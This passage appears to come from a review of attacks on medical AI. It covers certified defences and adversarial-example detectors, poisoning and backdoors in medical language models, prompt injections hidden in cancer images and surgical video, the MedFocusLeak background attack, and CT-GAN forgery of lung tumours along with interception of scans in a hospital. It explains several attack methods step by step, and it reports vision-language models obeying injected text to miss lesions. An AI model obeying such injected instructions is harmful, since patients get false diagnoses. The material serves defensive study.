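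More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius.

| Noise level | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
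| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which would allow a larger radius. That may help less in medicine, where some diagnoses depend on fine texture. Another practical drawback is that every diagnosis requires many runs of the model. The software can only estimate the vote from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

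A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. For example, a model that called every patient healthy could be certified on every image. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, studied tokenizers, which convert an image into a sequence of codes for another model to process. They added noise at the conversion step and took a vote among the resulting answers. With one tokenizer, they could certify at least 98% of the answers on chest X-rays and retina photographs, but only 50% of the answers were right, the same as guessing.

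### Detecting altered images

A detector checks the image for signs of tampering without changing the diagnostic model. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, built one on the idea that random noise disrupts an adversarial perturbation more easily than the underlying image. Their detector records the model's prediction, adds a little random noise to the image and runs the model again. The noise should barely change the prediction for a genuine image but should shift the prediction for an altered one back towards the true class. The detector tries eight samples of noise, takes the median and flags the image if the change is more than twice the standard deviation seen in clean images.

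The researchers tested the detector in the laboratory on children's chest X-rays, retina photographs and brain MRI scans, with three types of network for each. They altered the images using the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, a closely related iterative method, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label. On average, the detector flagged 94.8% of the altered images and 3.0% of the clean ones. Detection ranged from 81.7% to 99.8% depending on the attack, the network and the kind of image.

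Those averages are probably optimistic. The researchers tried five noise strengths and reported the one that worked best overall. They also left out failed attacks and images the model had misclassified before the attack. When they included these cases for one chest X-ray model, detection fell from 99.1% to 86.1%. The lower figure slightly understates the detector's usefulness, because failed attacks do not change a diagnosis.

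A bigger concern is that each iterative attack stopped as soon as the label flipped. This left the altered image just past the model's decision boundary, where a little noise could push it back. An attacker could move the image further across by running a few more iterations.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska conclude that nobody can craft an adaptive attack on their detector, meaning one designed with knowledge of how it works. They did not try to make one, although they criticise a rival detector for being vulnerable to such attacks. Earlier in the paper, they make the more careful claim that the detector's resistance to adaptive attacks depends on how hard it is to create an attack that survives noise. Han and colleagues showed that attacks can survive noise in another kind of medical data, using a heart tracing. An attacker who knew about the detector could add noise in each round of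 crafting the attack and keep the changes that fool the model on most of the noisy copies. If this worked, the model would give the same wrong diagnosis before and after noise was added, and the detector would miss the attack.

### Attackers who know the defence

Untested claims of this kind have a poor record. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand white-box attacks, though none had a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. Athalye and colleagues developed attacks that get around this.

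Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the image reaches the model. Raising a pixel from 0.30 to 0.31 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. Harmful changes still exist, however, because raising a pixel from 0.34 to 0.36 changes its rounded value from 0.3 to 0.4. An attacker who knows about the defence can compute the gradient as if the rounding were not there and use the resulting image against the defended model.

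The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two other ways that defences can hide gradients. Some defences randomly change the model or its input, so that the gradient differs each time. Others feed a network's output back through it repeatedly until the gradient becomes enormous or vanishes. An attacker can often overcome the randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs.

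One sign that a defence is hiding its gradients is a black-box attack that succeeds where a white-box attack fails, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more, so doing worse suggests that the defence has only made adversarial inputs harder to find. Researchers came to use five such signs as a checklist. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass the checklist and still hide its gradients. They consider this a common problem with defences that inject noise into the network.

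Medical defences have failed in the same way. Loughzali and colleagues tested six defences on four tokenizers, using chest X-rays, retina photographs and skin images. Those that retrained part of the tokenizer appeared to work well against fixed attacks, with an AUROC between 0.858 and 0.996. When the attack took the defence into account, the AUROC fell to about 0 for three of the four tokenizers. One defence trained the tokenizer on adversarial examples. It resisted the type of attack used in that training, but a differently designed attack again reduced the AUROC to about 0 on the same three tokenizers. Each test used only 128 images per dataset, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

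### When blurring makes things worse

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, audited a chest X-ray model with clinics in Nigeria in mind. They trained a standard network on 600 X-rays to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs. In a laboratory test on 150 more X-rays, it was right 89.3% of the time. A one-step white-box attack with a perturbation bound of 0.021 lowered its accuracy to 61.3%.

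Blurring the altered X-rays before classification lowered accuracy further, to 34.7%, about what guessing among three classes would give. A vote over five slightly shifted or flipped copies of each image raised it to 72.7%. Gabriel and Yusuf also tried a brief round of adversarial training. They say all three defences failed, but they give no figure for adversarial training.

They think the blur destroyed the fine texture the model needs without removing the perturbation. The loss of texture is plausible, but they did not test the model on blurred clean X-rays. If it also scored about 35% on those, the blur alone would explain the result. The result is not evidence against randomised smoothing, although the blur is also called "Gaussian smoothing", because blurring averages neighbouring pixels once and involves no vote or certificate.

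Gabriel and Yusuf also suggest that clinical models may already be in danger during routine use, because scanner calibration, image compression and network transmission can all change pixels by about 2%. Their argument considers only the size of a change, but its direction also matters. When Bortsova and colleagues shuffled their perturbation among the pixels, it did almost no harm.

Loughzali and colleagues make a more direct comparison. They asked a medical language model to identify the body part and type of image in 99 image-question pairs that it had previously answered correctly. After their attack, it answered 1% correctly, compared with 98% after random changes of the same maximum size. They too warn that ordinary image artefacts could cause the same failures, although their result with random changes makes this less likely.

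Real artefacts are not purely random. Compression leaves regular patterns and a badly calibrated scanner may brighten a whole region, and either could lower a model's accuracy. A hospital should test for this with real compressed images and real scanners, which neither team did.

### Using AI agents as auditors

Few hospitals have staff who can run such tests. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, asked whether AI agents, here language models that can write and run their own code, could do it for them. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions for four tests:

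- how far the AUROC falls under a one-step adversarial attack
- whether the model's answers reveal which patients were in its training data
- how well its predicted risks match what happened
- how far a patient's data must move towards a case of the opposite class before the prediction changes

The agent had to write the code, combine the results into a score out of 100 and save a report. Eniolade counted a run as fully successful if the total was within 5 points of a reference answer and each part was within 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three agents each made three attempts on each of six clinical models, for a total of 54 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 succeeded in all 18 of their runs, and GPT-4o in 11. Of GPT-4o's seven failed runs, five produced no report, one produced an empty file and one added up the parts wrongly. The experiment cost about $47.

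The study shows that agents can follow a detailed audit plan cheaply, but not that they can find weaknesses by themselves, because the instructions included outlines of the attack code. All six models were also small and worked from tables of numbers, such as cell measurements or vital signs. Eniolade says the task would need changes before it could be used on the deep networks that read scans.

The score needs careful interpretation. The adversarial test counts for 35 points, so a model that fails it completely but does perfectly on the rest still scores 65, which is enough for a "conditional" rating. Two models got full marks on the test after adversarial training, but the attack used gradients from a simpler substitute model. Eniolade acknowledges that the two models may have resisted the attack, or that the substitute's gradients may not have worked against them. An audit with a fixed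 list of attacks therefore has the same weakness as the evaluations that Athalye and colleagues overturned.

### What protection costs in everyday accuracy

Researchers have not found a way to avoid the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that several studies of randomised smoothing suggest the trade-off is inherent in the method. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training works better with larger networks, but even their large network lost accuracy on ordinary images.

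Their CIFAR-10 figures suggest roughly when a defense is worth the lost accuracy. Suppose an undefended model is right on 95.2% of ordinary images and no attacked ones, like the models in Finlayson and colleagues' white-box tests. The defended model is right on 87.3% of ordinary images and 45.8% of attacked ones, so it makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 15% of all images are attacked. For a hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year and is never attacked, the same loss of accuracy would mean 7,900 extra wrong results. The figures come from photographs of everyday objects, so the loss on medical images could be smaller or larger.

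Detection leaves the model's accuracy unchanged but produces false alarms. If one image in 10,000 is altered, a million images would include 100 altered ones. At Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's average rates, the detector would catch about 95 of them and also flag about 30,000 genuine images. Only about one alarm in 317 would be real, and staff would probably stop taking them seriously.

These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful and attacks as evenly spread, and neither is true. A fraudulent clinic might alter a large share of the images it submits, so an insurer that checks claims automatically has more reason to accept a less accurate model. In a hospital, an attacker is more likely to target a single patient, whose missed cancer barely affects the average. But a hospital can often protect that patient without making the model less accurate, for example by having the scanner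 sign each image cryptographically so that later changes can be detected. The insurer can't rely on signatures in the same way, because a dishonest clinic controls the camera.

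## Poisoned training text and hidden instructions in medical language models

Scanners can sign images to show that nobody has altered them, but large language models depend on a great deal of unsigned text. Developers train these models to continue a piece of text, mostly using text from the public web. In a hospital, a model might summarise a patient's notes or answer a doctor's question about a drug. A vision-language model also accepts images and can write a report on a scan. An attacker can poison the training text by planting false medical claims in it, or hide instructions in the notes and images that the finished model reads, which is called prompt injection.

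### False articles in the training text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated a poisoning attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers often use for training and that includes medical papers from PubMed. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team used AI to write 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours. In one experiment, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) with vaccine misinformation. This was 0.001% of the text and took 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each.

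Harmful content in the trained model's output rose by 4.8%. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, add that the harmful passages came in response to adversarial prompts, so the figure does not describe everyday questions from patients. They give neither the rate for a clean model nor the criterion for calling a passage harmful. If the clean model's rate were 10%, the poisoned model's rate could be 14.8% or about 10.5%, depending on whether the increase is absolute or relative. The figure is therefore better evidence that the poisoning worked than of how many people it would hurt.

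An attacker could poison training text without access to the developer's computers. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team did the work, explains that false articles could be hidden in parts of a web page's code that browsers don't display. A program that collects training text could still pick them up. One of the team's examples was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. Artsi and colleagues report that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset come from unmoderated web sources.

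An attacker who has a copy of a model can plant false information in it without altering its training data. The attack in the *Nature Medicine* study changed the training text, whereas *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes directly editing 1.1% of a model's parameters. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical facts, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. An attacker could use this method to alter a freely available model and distribute copies of it.

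### Why the usual tests missed the damage

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models. One likely reason is that a benchmark score averages over many subjects. If 5 of 1,000 questions concern vaccines and the poisoned model gets all 5 wrong, its score falls by at most half a percentage point. Multiple-choice questions may also miss the problem because the model only has to pick from the listed answers, whereas it writes its own answers to patients.

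Common repairs did not help much either. Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) reports that the corruption persisted after further training and with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question.

Checks designed to catch hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models often make without any attack, may also fail on poisoned models. Artsi and colleagues describe one check that asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. If the answers disagree, the model is probably wrong. But a model that has learned a false claim from 2,000 articles may repeat it every time and pass. In another check, the model reviews each factual claim in its own draft, but a poisoned model would review the draft with the same poisoned parameters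 that produced it.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the relationships between them. For example, a graph might record that metformin treats type 2 diabetes. Software flags an answer if the graph does not support its medical claims. The method needs only the model's output, so it works with any model, and NYU Langone says it runs on consumer hardware in close to real time.

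In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Artsi and colleagues reported a precision (the share of flagged passages that were harmful) of 81.3% and an F1 score, which combines the two measures, of 85.7%. The three figures are slightly inconsistent, since catching 91.9% with an F1 score of 85.7% implies a precision of about 80.3%.

As with the detector for altered images, a larger share of the warnings would be false in ordinary use than in the test. If half the passages in the test were harmful, the check must have flagged slightly more than a fifth of the harmless ones. At that rate, if 1 in 100 answers in a clinic were harmful, the check would give about nine correct warnings and more than 200 false ones for every 1,000 answers. It might still be useful as a prompt to look something up, but blocking every flagged answer would be impractical for a hospital.

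The graph itself may also be wrong or incomplete. If it lacks a link for a new drug, the software could flag a true statement. Researchers build many of these graphs from the medical literature. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could corrupt them with text written by a language model. A hospital that relies on a graph therefore needs to know who can add to it.

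### Does a larger model need more poison?

Alber and colleagues measured their attack as a share of the training text. If an attack's success depends on that share, a model trained on ten times as much text would need ten times as many false articles, and the largest models would be the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

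The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. This was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers chose this backdoor because they could measure it without further training.

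The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack therefore remained about equally effective while the poisoned share fell more than twentyfold. The team found the same pattern when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned finished models to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned text.

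The study by Souly and colleagues does not show that 250 web pages can make any model give false medical advice. Their trigger was a rare phrase, so almost nothing else in the training text contradicted what came after it. A false claim about vaccines, however, is contradicted by every accurate article on vaccines, and a larger training set contains more of those. The number of false articles needed may therefore grow with the training set, but they did not test this. They also tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

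The finding is more relevant to a medical backdoor, such as a model that recommends the wrong dose only when a certain phrase appears in the notes. Benchmarks would miss the backdoor unless they contained the phrase. But the attacker would also have to get the phrase into the right patient's record. Developers may not be able to dilute a backdoor enough to remove it by adding more clean text.

### Instructions hidden in cancer images

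In prompt injection, an attacker without access to the training data writes an instruction into the material a model is asked to examine, and the model may follow it. A language model receives the doctor's question and the patient's notes as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell the doctor's instructions from the material it is examining. Vision-language models can also read words in an image, so an attacker can place the instruction there too.

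*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a laboratory simulation with images from 18 patients. It used three images each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscopy, and every image showed a confirmed cancer that looked highly suspicious. The team asked four general-purpose models to describe the images and fill in a template. They excluded Google's Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards stopped it from reading radiology images.

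The researchers added an instruction to report healthy tissue either in the written question, in the image itself or in another image shown just before it. In the images, they wrote the instruction in large high-contrast letters, in letters almost the same colour as the background, or in very small ones. A physician judged whether each answer had missed the lesion.

| Model | Lesions missed without an injected instruction | Lesions missed with one |
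|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even without an attack, the models missed between a sixth and two fifths of obvious cancers, so none was fit to read these images on its own. All 18 images contained a cancer, so the experiment could not measure false alarms, and a model that reported a tumour in every image would have had a perfect score.

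The averages also combine easier and harder security tests. In the written version, the researchers put the instruction openly beside the question, where models are normally supposed to follow instructions. The faint text in images is closer to a real attack. It worked about as well as the conspicuous text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but the miss rate was much lower for the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of lesions with the faint text, fewer than it missed with no instruction at all, so there is no sign this version of the attack affected it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33%, roughly twice its normal rate.

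Clusmann and colleagues then tried two defences. They reminded the model to behave ethically, and had a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first answer. The defences failed on Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Reka Core, whether used separately or together. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder lowered the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

### Newer models and surgical video

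In July 2026, some of the same researchers reported a test on video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) gave four models 100 short clips from surgery and endoscopy. The tasks included spotting a needle or sponge, detecting bleeding or a polyp, and rating the surgeon's skill. The researchers put a false statement either in the written question or on the video. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

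| Model | No attack | False statement in the question | False statement throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted much better than its predecessor, and it sometimes warned about inconsistent markings in the video. It still answered half the questions wrong when the false statement stayed on screen. Messages shown more briefly caused fewer errors. When the text appeared only near the start, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 71% of questions correctly and o4-mini-high 44%.

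Zhang and colleagues also tested for false alarms, which the cancer study had not done. On ten clips with no bleeding, a message claiming there was bleeding lowered Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 90% to 67%. On ten clips with visible bleeding, a message claiming there was none lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. An overlay resembling ordinary device information was less effective on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was still right 93% of the time, but it misled o4-mini-high on half the clips, as often as the conspicuous message did. With only ten clips per condition, small differences between models mean little.

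Zhang and colleagues asked the models to describe the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before deciding whether the patient was bleeding. Under attack, the models made mistakes in these descriptions too, and the team concludes that the injected text disrupts perception. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that a model which has accepted the false message writes a description to match it. Describing the scene first raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

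Developers have since released newer models, so these figures indicate the kind of failure to test for but not the failure rate of a product that a hospital might buy today.

### Hiding a false report in the background

Prompt injection leaves readable words somewhere in the input. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attack called MedFocusLeak that instead uses a pattern in parts of the image that do not show the disease.

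The attack begins with a plausible but false report written by a language model. The software turns the report into a target that combines text and image, locates the diseased area of the scan and selects ten square patches outside it. It then adjusts the pixels in those patches over 300 rounds so that four publicly available image models represent the scan in a way that resembles the false report. The calculation also draws the models' attention away from the disease and towards the patches. The attack is black-box, meaning it has no access to the internal workings of the models under test, so a pattern developed on the four public models has to transfer to them.

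They tested six models on 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms and skin photographs. They used a language model to rate how far each diagnosis had moved in the intended direction without becoming implausible, and combined this rating with a measure of how closely the altered image resembled the original. The combined score was 0.67 for InternVL and 0.63 for Qwen 2.5-VL, both openly available. It was 0.57 and 0.34 for two specialised medical models, BioMedLLaMA-Vision and MedVLM-R1, and about 0.41 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

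The score also depends on image quality, so 0.41 does not mean that the model misdiagnosed 41% of the scans. Ghosh and colleagues report 0.408 for GPT-5, the same as for Gemini, and say that this nearly doubles the best rival attack's 0.225. But their table lists an older attack at 0.33 on GPT-5, so the improvement was probably smaller.

They suggest that models trained to reason step by step resist the attack better, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1 had low scores. Two models are not much evidence for that. The image-reading components of these two models may be less similar to the four models used to develop the attack, and Bortsova and colleagues found that such differences matter a great deal for classifiers.

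The attack may also be easier to see than its makers claim. It can change a pixel's brightness by up to 16 of 255 levels, about six times the limit at which Bortsova and colleagues could already see faint changes on chest X-rays. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated the images' quality at 3.5 on average, compared with 3.1 and 1.5 for two rival attacks. These ratings support the claim that the attack is less conspicuous than the other two, but they are weak evidence that it would deceive a specialist. Microscope slides are a harder target because they have little background to alter.

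Noise and image-cleaning software weakened the attack but did not stop it. The language model's rating of the attack, before the adjustment for image quality, fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 on Qwen and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on BioMedLLaMA-Vision.

### Who can attack, and what a clinician could notice

The background attack is still an evasion attack, so it also needs computation and a suitable substitute model. Poisoning and prompt injection need different skills and put different patients at risk.

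| | Evasion of a classifier | Poisoned training text | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must be able to do | Alter the image and compute the change on the model or a similar one | Publish text that a developer later collects | Add words to a note, an image or the request sent to the model |
| Patients one attack can reach | Usually one for each altered image | Anyone whose case involves the poisoned topic, in every model trained on the text | Usually one for each altered file, or many if the words are in a shared template or a device's overlay |
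| What a clinician could notice | A result that contradicts the scan | A claim that contradicts medical knowledge | A result that contradicts the scan, or the added words themselves |

Prompt injection requires the least expertise, because the attacker only has to write a sentence. Getting that sentence into the model's input is harder. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals often receive scans from outside clinics, on discs or through shared servers, and then send them to a model run by another company. A malicious browser extension could also change a request after the doctor has written it. Clinical notes such as referral letters could also carry hidden instructions, since they may go straight into a model that summarises the patient's history.

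An attacker who poisons training text cannot control when the false claim reaches patients or which patients it reaches. It may reach them months later or never, depending on whether a developer collects the page that contains it. Poisoning is therefore of little use to someone who wants to harm a particular patient, but a group that wants people to distrust a vaccine might accept the uncertainty because one campaign could affect several models.

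Like faint noise, a prompt injection leaves the tumour visible to a clinician who looks at the scan. In the cancer study, a few answers revealed the attack because they reported no disease but added that the model had ignored it as instructed. The researchers counted these answers as harmless. In an operating theatre there is less time to compare the model's answer with the image, and a false bleeding alert could distract the surgeon.

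Poisoned advice is harder to recognise, partly because unpoisoned models also make many mistakes. Artsi and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency-department visits. Only 33% of the summaries were free of errors, and 42% contained hallucinations, so a doctor might correct a planted claim without suspecting an attack.

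## Cancers added to and removed from CT scans

Attacks that use faint noise or hidden instructions leave the tumour visible, so a radiologist who looks at the scan can overrule the model. That safeguard fails if an attacker changes the anatomy shown in the scan. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) wrote software that adds or removes lung tumours in CT scans. They tested the altered scans on three radiologists and a screening model, and separately checked whether they could intercept scans in a working hospital.

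Zhou and colleagues later forged mammograms, which are flat images. A CT scan is harder to forge because it is a stack of hundreds of slices, and a false tumour has to keep a believable shape from one slice to the next.

### How the software fills in a tumour

CT-GAN is built on a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. Training adjusts the generator so that its images fool the discriminator more often. After training, the attacker keeps only the generator.

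The version in CT-GAN fills in a missing part of an image, which is called in-painting. During training, the software takes a cube of lung from a real scan, 32 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) on each side, and blanks out a 16-voxel cube in the middle. The generator fills the gap using the tissue around it. The discriminator receives the surrounding tissue as well as the filling, so it can reject a nodule that looks realistic by itself but does not join the nearby airways.

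The training examples determine what appears in the gap. Nodules are small lumps in the lung. Most nodules under 8 mm across are harmless, but larger ones may be cancer. Mirsky and colleagues trained one generator on nodules of 10 to 16 mm, so it fills every gap with a large nodule. They trained a second on harmless nodules under 3 mm, so it fills the gap with tissue that looks healthy. A free collection of 888 scans contained only 169 suitable large nodules, but the team flipped, shifted and rotated them to make 11,323 examples. Each generator took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

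To alter a scan, the software works through these steps:

1. Find a nodule to remove, or a plausible place for a new one, and cut out the cube around it.
2. Rescale the cube so that distances are the same in every direction, and increase the contrast.
3. Blank out the middle and let the generator fill it.
4. Undo the rescaling and the change in contrast.
5. Add noise to hide the blur that rescaling causes, blend the new tissue with the old and paste the cube back.

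A whole scan can contain 157 million voxels, far more than such a network could handle at the time. The cube has only 32,768.

The blending step decides how much of the original scan survives at each voxel. CT scanners record density in Hounsfield units, in which air is about -1,000 and water is 0. The software computes a weight

w = g / (1 + e^(-(x + 500)/70))

where x is the generated density and g falls from 1 at the centre of the cube towards 0 at its edges. The final density is w times the generated value plus (1 - w) times the original. Suppose the software is adding a tumour. Near the centre, a generated voxel of solid tissue with a density of 0 has a weight of 0.999 and replaces the original almost completely. A generated voxel of air-filled lung at -850 has a weight of only 0.007, so the original stays. The scan therefore gains a lump but keeps its own air and noise around it.

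The team also checked whether an attacker needs a neural network. They automatically pasted nodules cut from other scans into 10 healthy scans, mixed these with 10 scans that showed real cancers, and gave all 20 to one radiologist. The radiologist recognised every forgery but also called three of the real cancers fake. The pasted nodules cut across airways, and their noise did not match the surrounding tissue. Only one radiologist took this test, the same one who noticed a telltale pattern in some of CT-GAN's tumours, so others might do worse.

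### The trial with radiologists

The three radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience. They first diagnosed 80 lung scans without knowing that the team had altered any of them, and spent about 10 minutes on each. The screening model had won a 2017 lung cancer diagnosis competition that offered $1 million in prizes. The table shows how many patients each reader misdiagnosed.

| Scans | Radiologist, 2 years | Radiologist, 5 years | Radiologist, 7 years | Screening model |
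|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, unaltered | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Real cancer, unaltered | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cancer added | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The radiologists were competent, making one mistake in 60 readings of unaltered scans. They were wrong in 89 of 90 readings when the team had added a tumour and in 81 of 90 when it had removed one. Mirsky and colleagues report a higher figure for removal, 94% in their introduction and 95.8% in their results, but their counts for individual patients come to 90%. They also claim that the diagnostic model misdiagnosed every altered scan, but it still detected cancer in four of the 30 scans with removals. These discrepancies are small compared with the effect of the alterations.

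The radiologists agreed that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all needed follow-up. Only one radiologist reported anything unusual, some noise where the team had removed a tumour.

The team then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the forgeries in 20 more scans. According to the paper's introduction, they still misjudged 60% of the added tumours and 87% of the removed ones. The results section gives 70% and 90%. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021), a comparison of automatic detectors, repeats the introduction's figures. By either set of figures, the warning helped much more with added tumours, as one would expect, because a removed tumour leaves nothing to inspect.

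The radiologists were worse at detecting removals than the percentages suggest. They recognised 2 of the 30 places where a tumour was missing and wrongly suspected a removal in 5 of 23 unaltered places, so when they reported a missing tumour, they were more likely to be wrong than right. They had little confidence in their answers, and Mirsky and colleagues think that many would not report their suspicions.

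The trial used only three radiologists, none with more than seven years of experience. Their results do not show how a chest specialist with 20 years of practice would do, although the team argue that more readers would probably not change the results because these three agreed so closely. The trial's scans also came from the same public collection as the training examples, so the forgeries might look less natural in scans from an unfamiliar machine. The paper mentions no earlier scans or medical histories for the radiologists to consult. In practice, a radiologist would often have a previous scan to compare, which could expose the forgery unless the attacker had changed that scan too.

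### Why a second reader does not help

Unlike faint adversarial noise, the forgeries did not depend on a particular model. Mirsky and colleagues made them without using the screening model, yet it misread nearly all the altered scans, because a convincing image of a tumour should lead any competent reader to the same diagnosis.

As with the forged mammograms, making the model more resistant to noise would not help. A second opinion does not help either if the second doctor opens the same file. The hospital needs evidence from outside the file, such as a biopsy or a new scan. Even a new scan may not be enough if the attacker's software is still in the hospital's systems. Mirsky and colleagues found that they could control the size of a false nodule, which would let an attacker make it appear to grow between visits.

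Some attackers could achieve their goal even if the patient were never treated. One of the team's examples is a political candidate who withdraws from an election after a false cancer diagnosis. In another, an extortionist alters a few scans and demands money to reveal which ones. Doctors could still open all of the hospital's scans, but they could not rely on any of them without knowing which had been altered.

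### From the scanner to the archive

A technician controls a CT scanner from a workstation, typically a Windows computer. The workstation sends each scan to the PACS server in the DICOM format, which combines the images with details such as the spacing between slices. The server stores the scan and sends it to the radiologist's computer on request. A separate radiology information system tracks orders and reports, and some hospitals add a web server so that radiologists can read scans remotely.

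An attacker can alter a scan while it is moving between these machines or sitting in storage. An attacker who controls the archive can access every patient's scans, while one who controls a single radiologist's computer can access those opened there. Neither machine has to be on the internet for an attacker to reach it. Hospitals usually connect the archive to their internal network so that other departments can see scans, and staff on that network read email and browse the web.

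Many archives were on the internet, and Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers with a quick search. A US government alert, *Picture Archiving Communication Systems (PACS) Vulnerability* (American Hospital Association), reports that researchers identified thousands of vulnerable servers in American health care in September 2019. The government repeated its warning in December 2020. According to the American Hospital Association's (2020) summary, attackers could view and manipulate scans because of default passwords, passwords permanently built into the software, and software that did not check who was connecting.

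#### The test in a working hospital

With the hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tried to intercept scans in its radiology department. They went in at night after cleaners had opened the doors, and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the network. They then scanned a medical dummy rather than a patient.

The hospital's system sent the scan twice. One copy went to an internal web viewer without encryption. The other went to the archive over TLS, the protocol that protects most websites, but the team could read that copy too. Within 10 minutes, the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

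The test shows that an intruder could access the scans at one hospital in 2019. The team say they also manipulated scans there, although their detailed account describes only interception. The radiologists in the trial did not read scans that had passed through the hospital's network, so the study did not test the two parts of the attack together. The hospital was not alone in leaving encryption off. The supplier of its PACS software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the team that its customers do not turn on encryption because "it is not common practice".

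### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Encryption in transit scrambles a scan before one machine sends it to another. If set up properly, it prevents a device on the route from reading the scan or changing it unnoticed, and it would have defeated the interception in the hospital test. It does not protect the scan after it arrives, because the receiving machine decrypts it.

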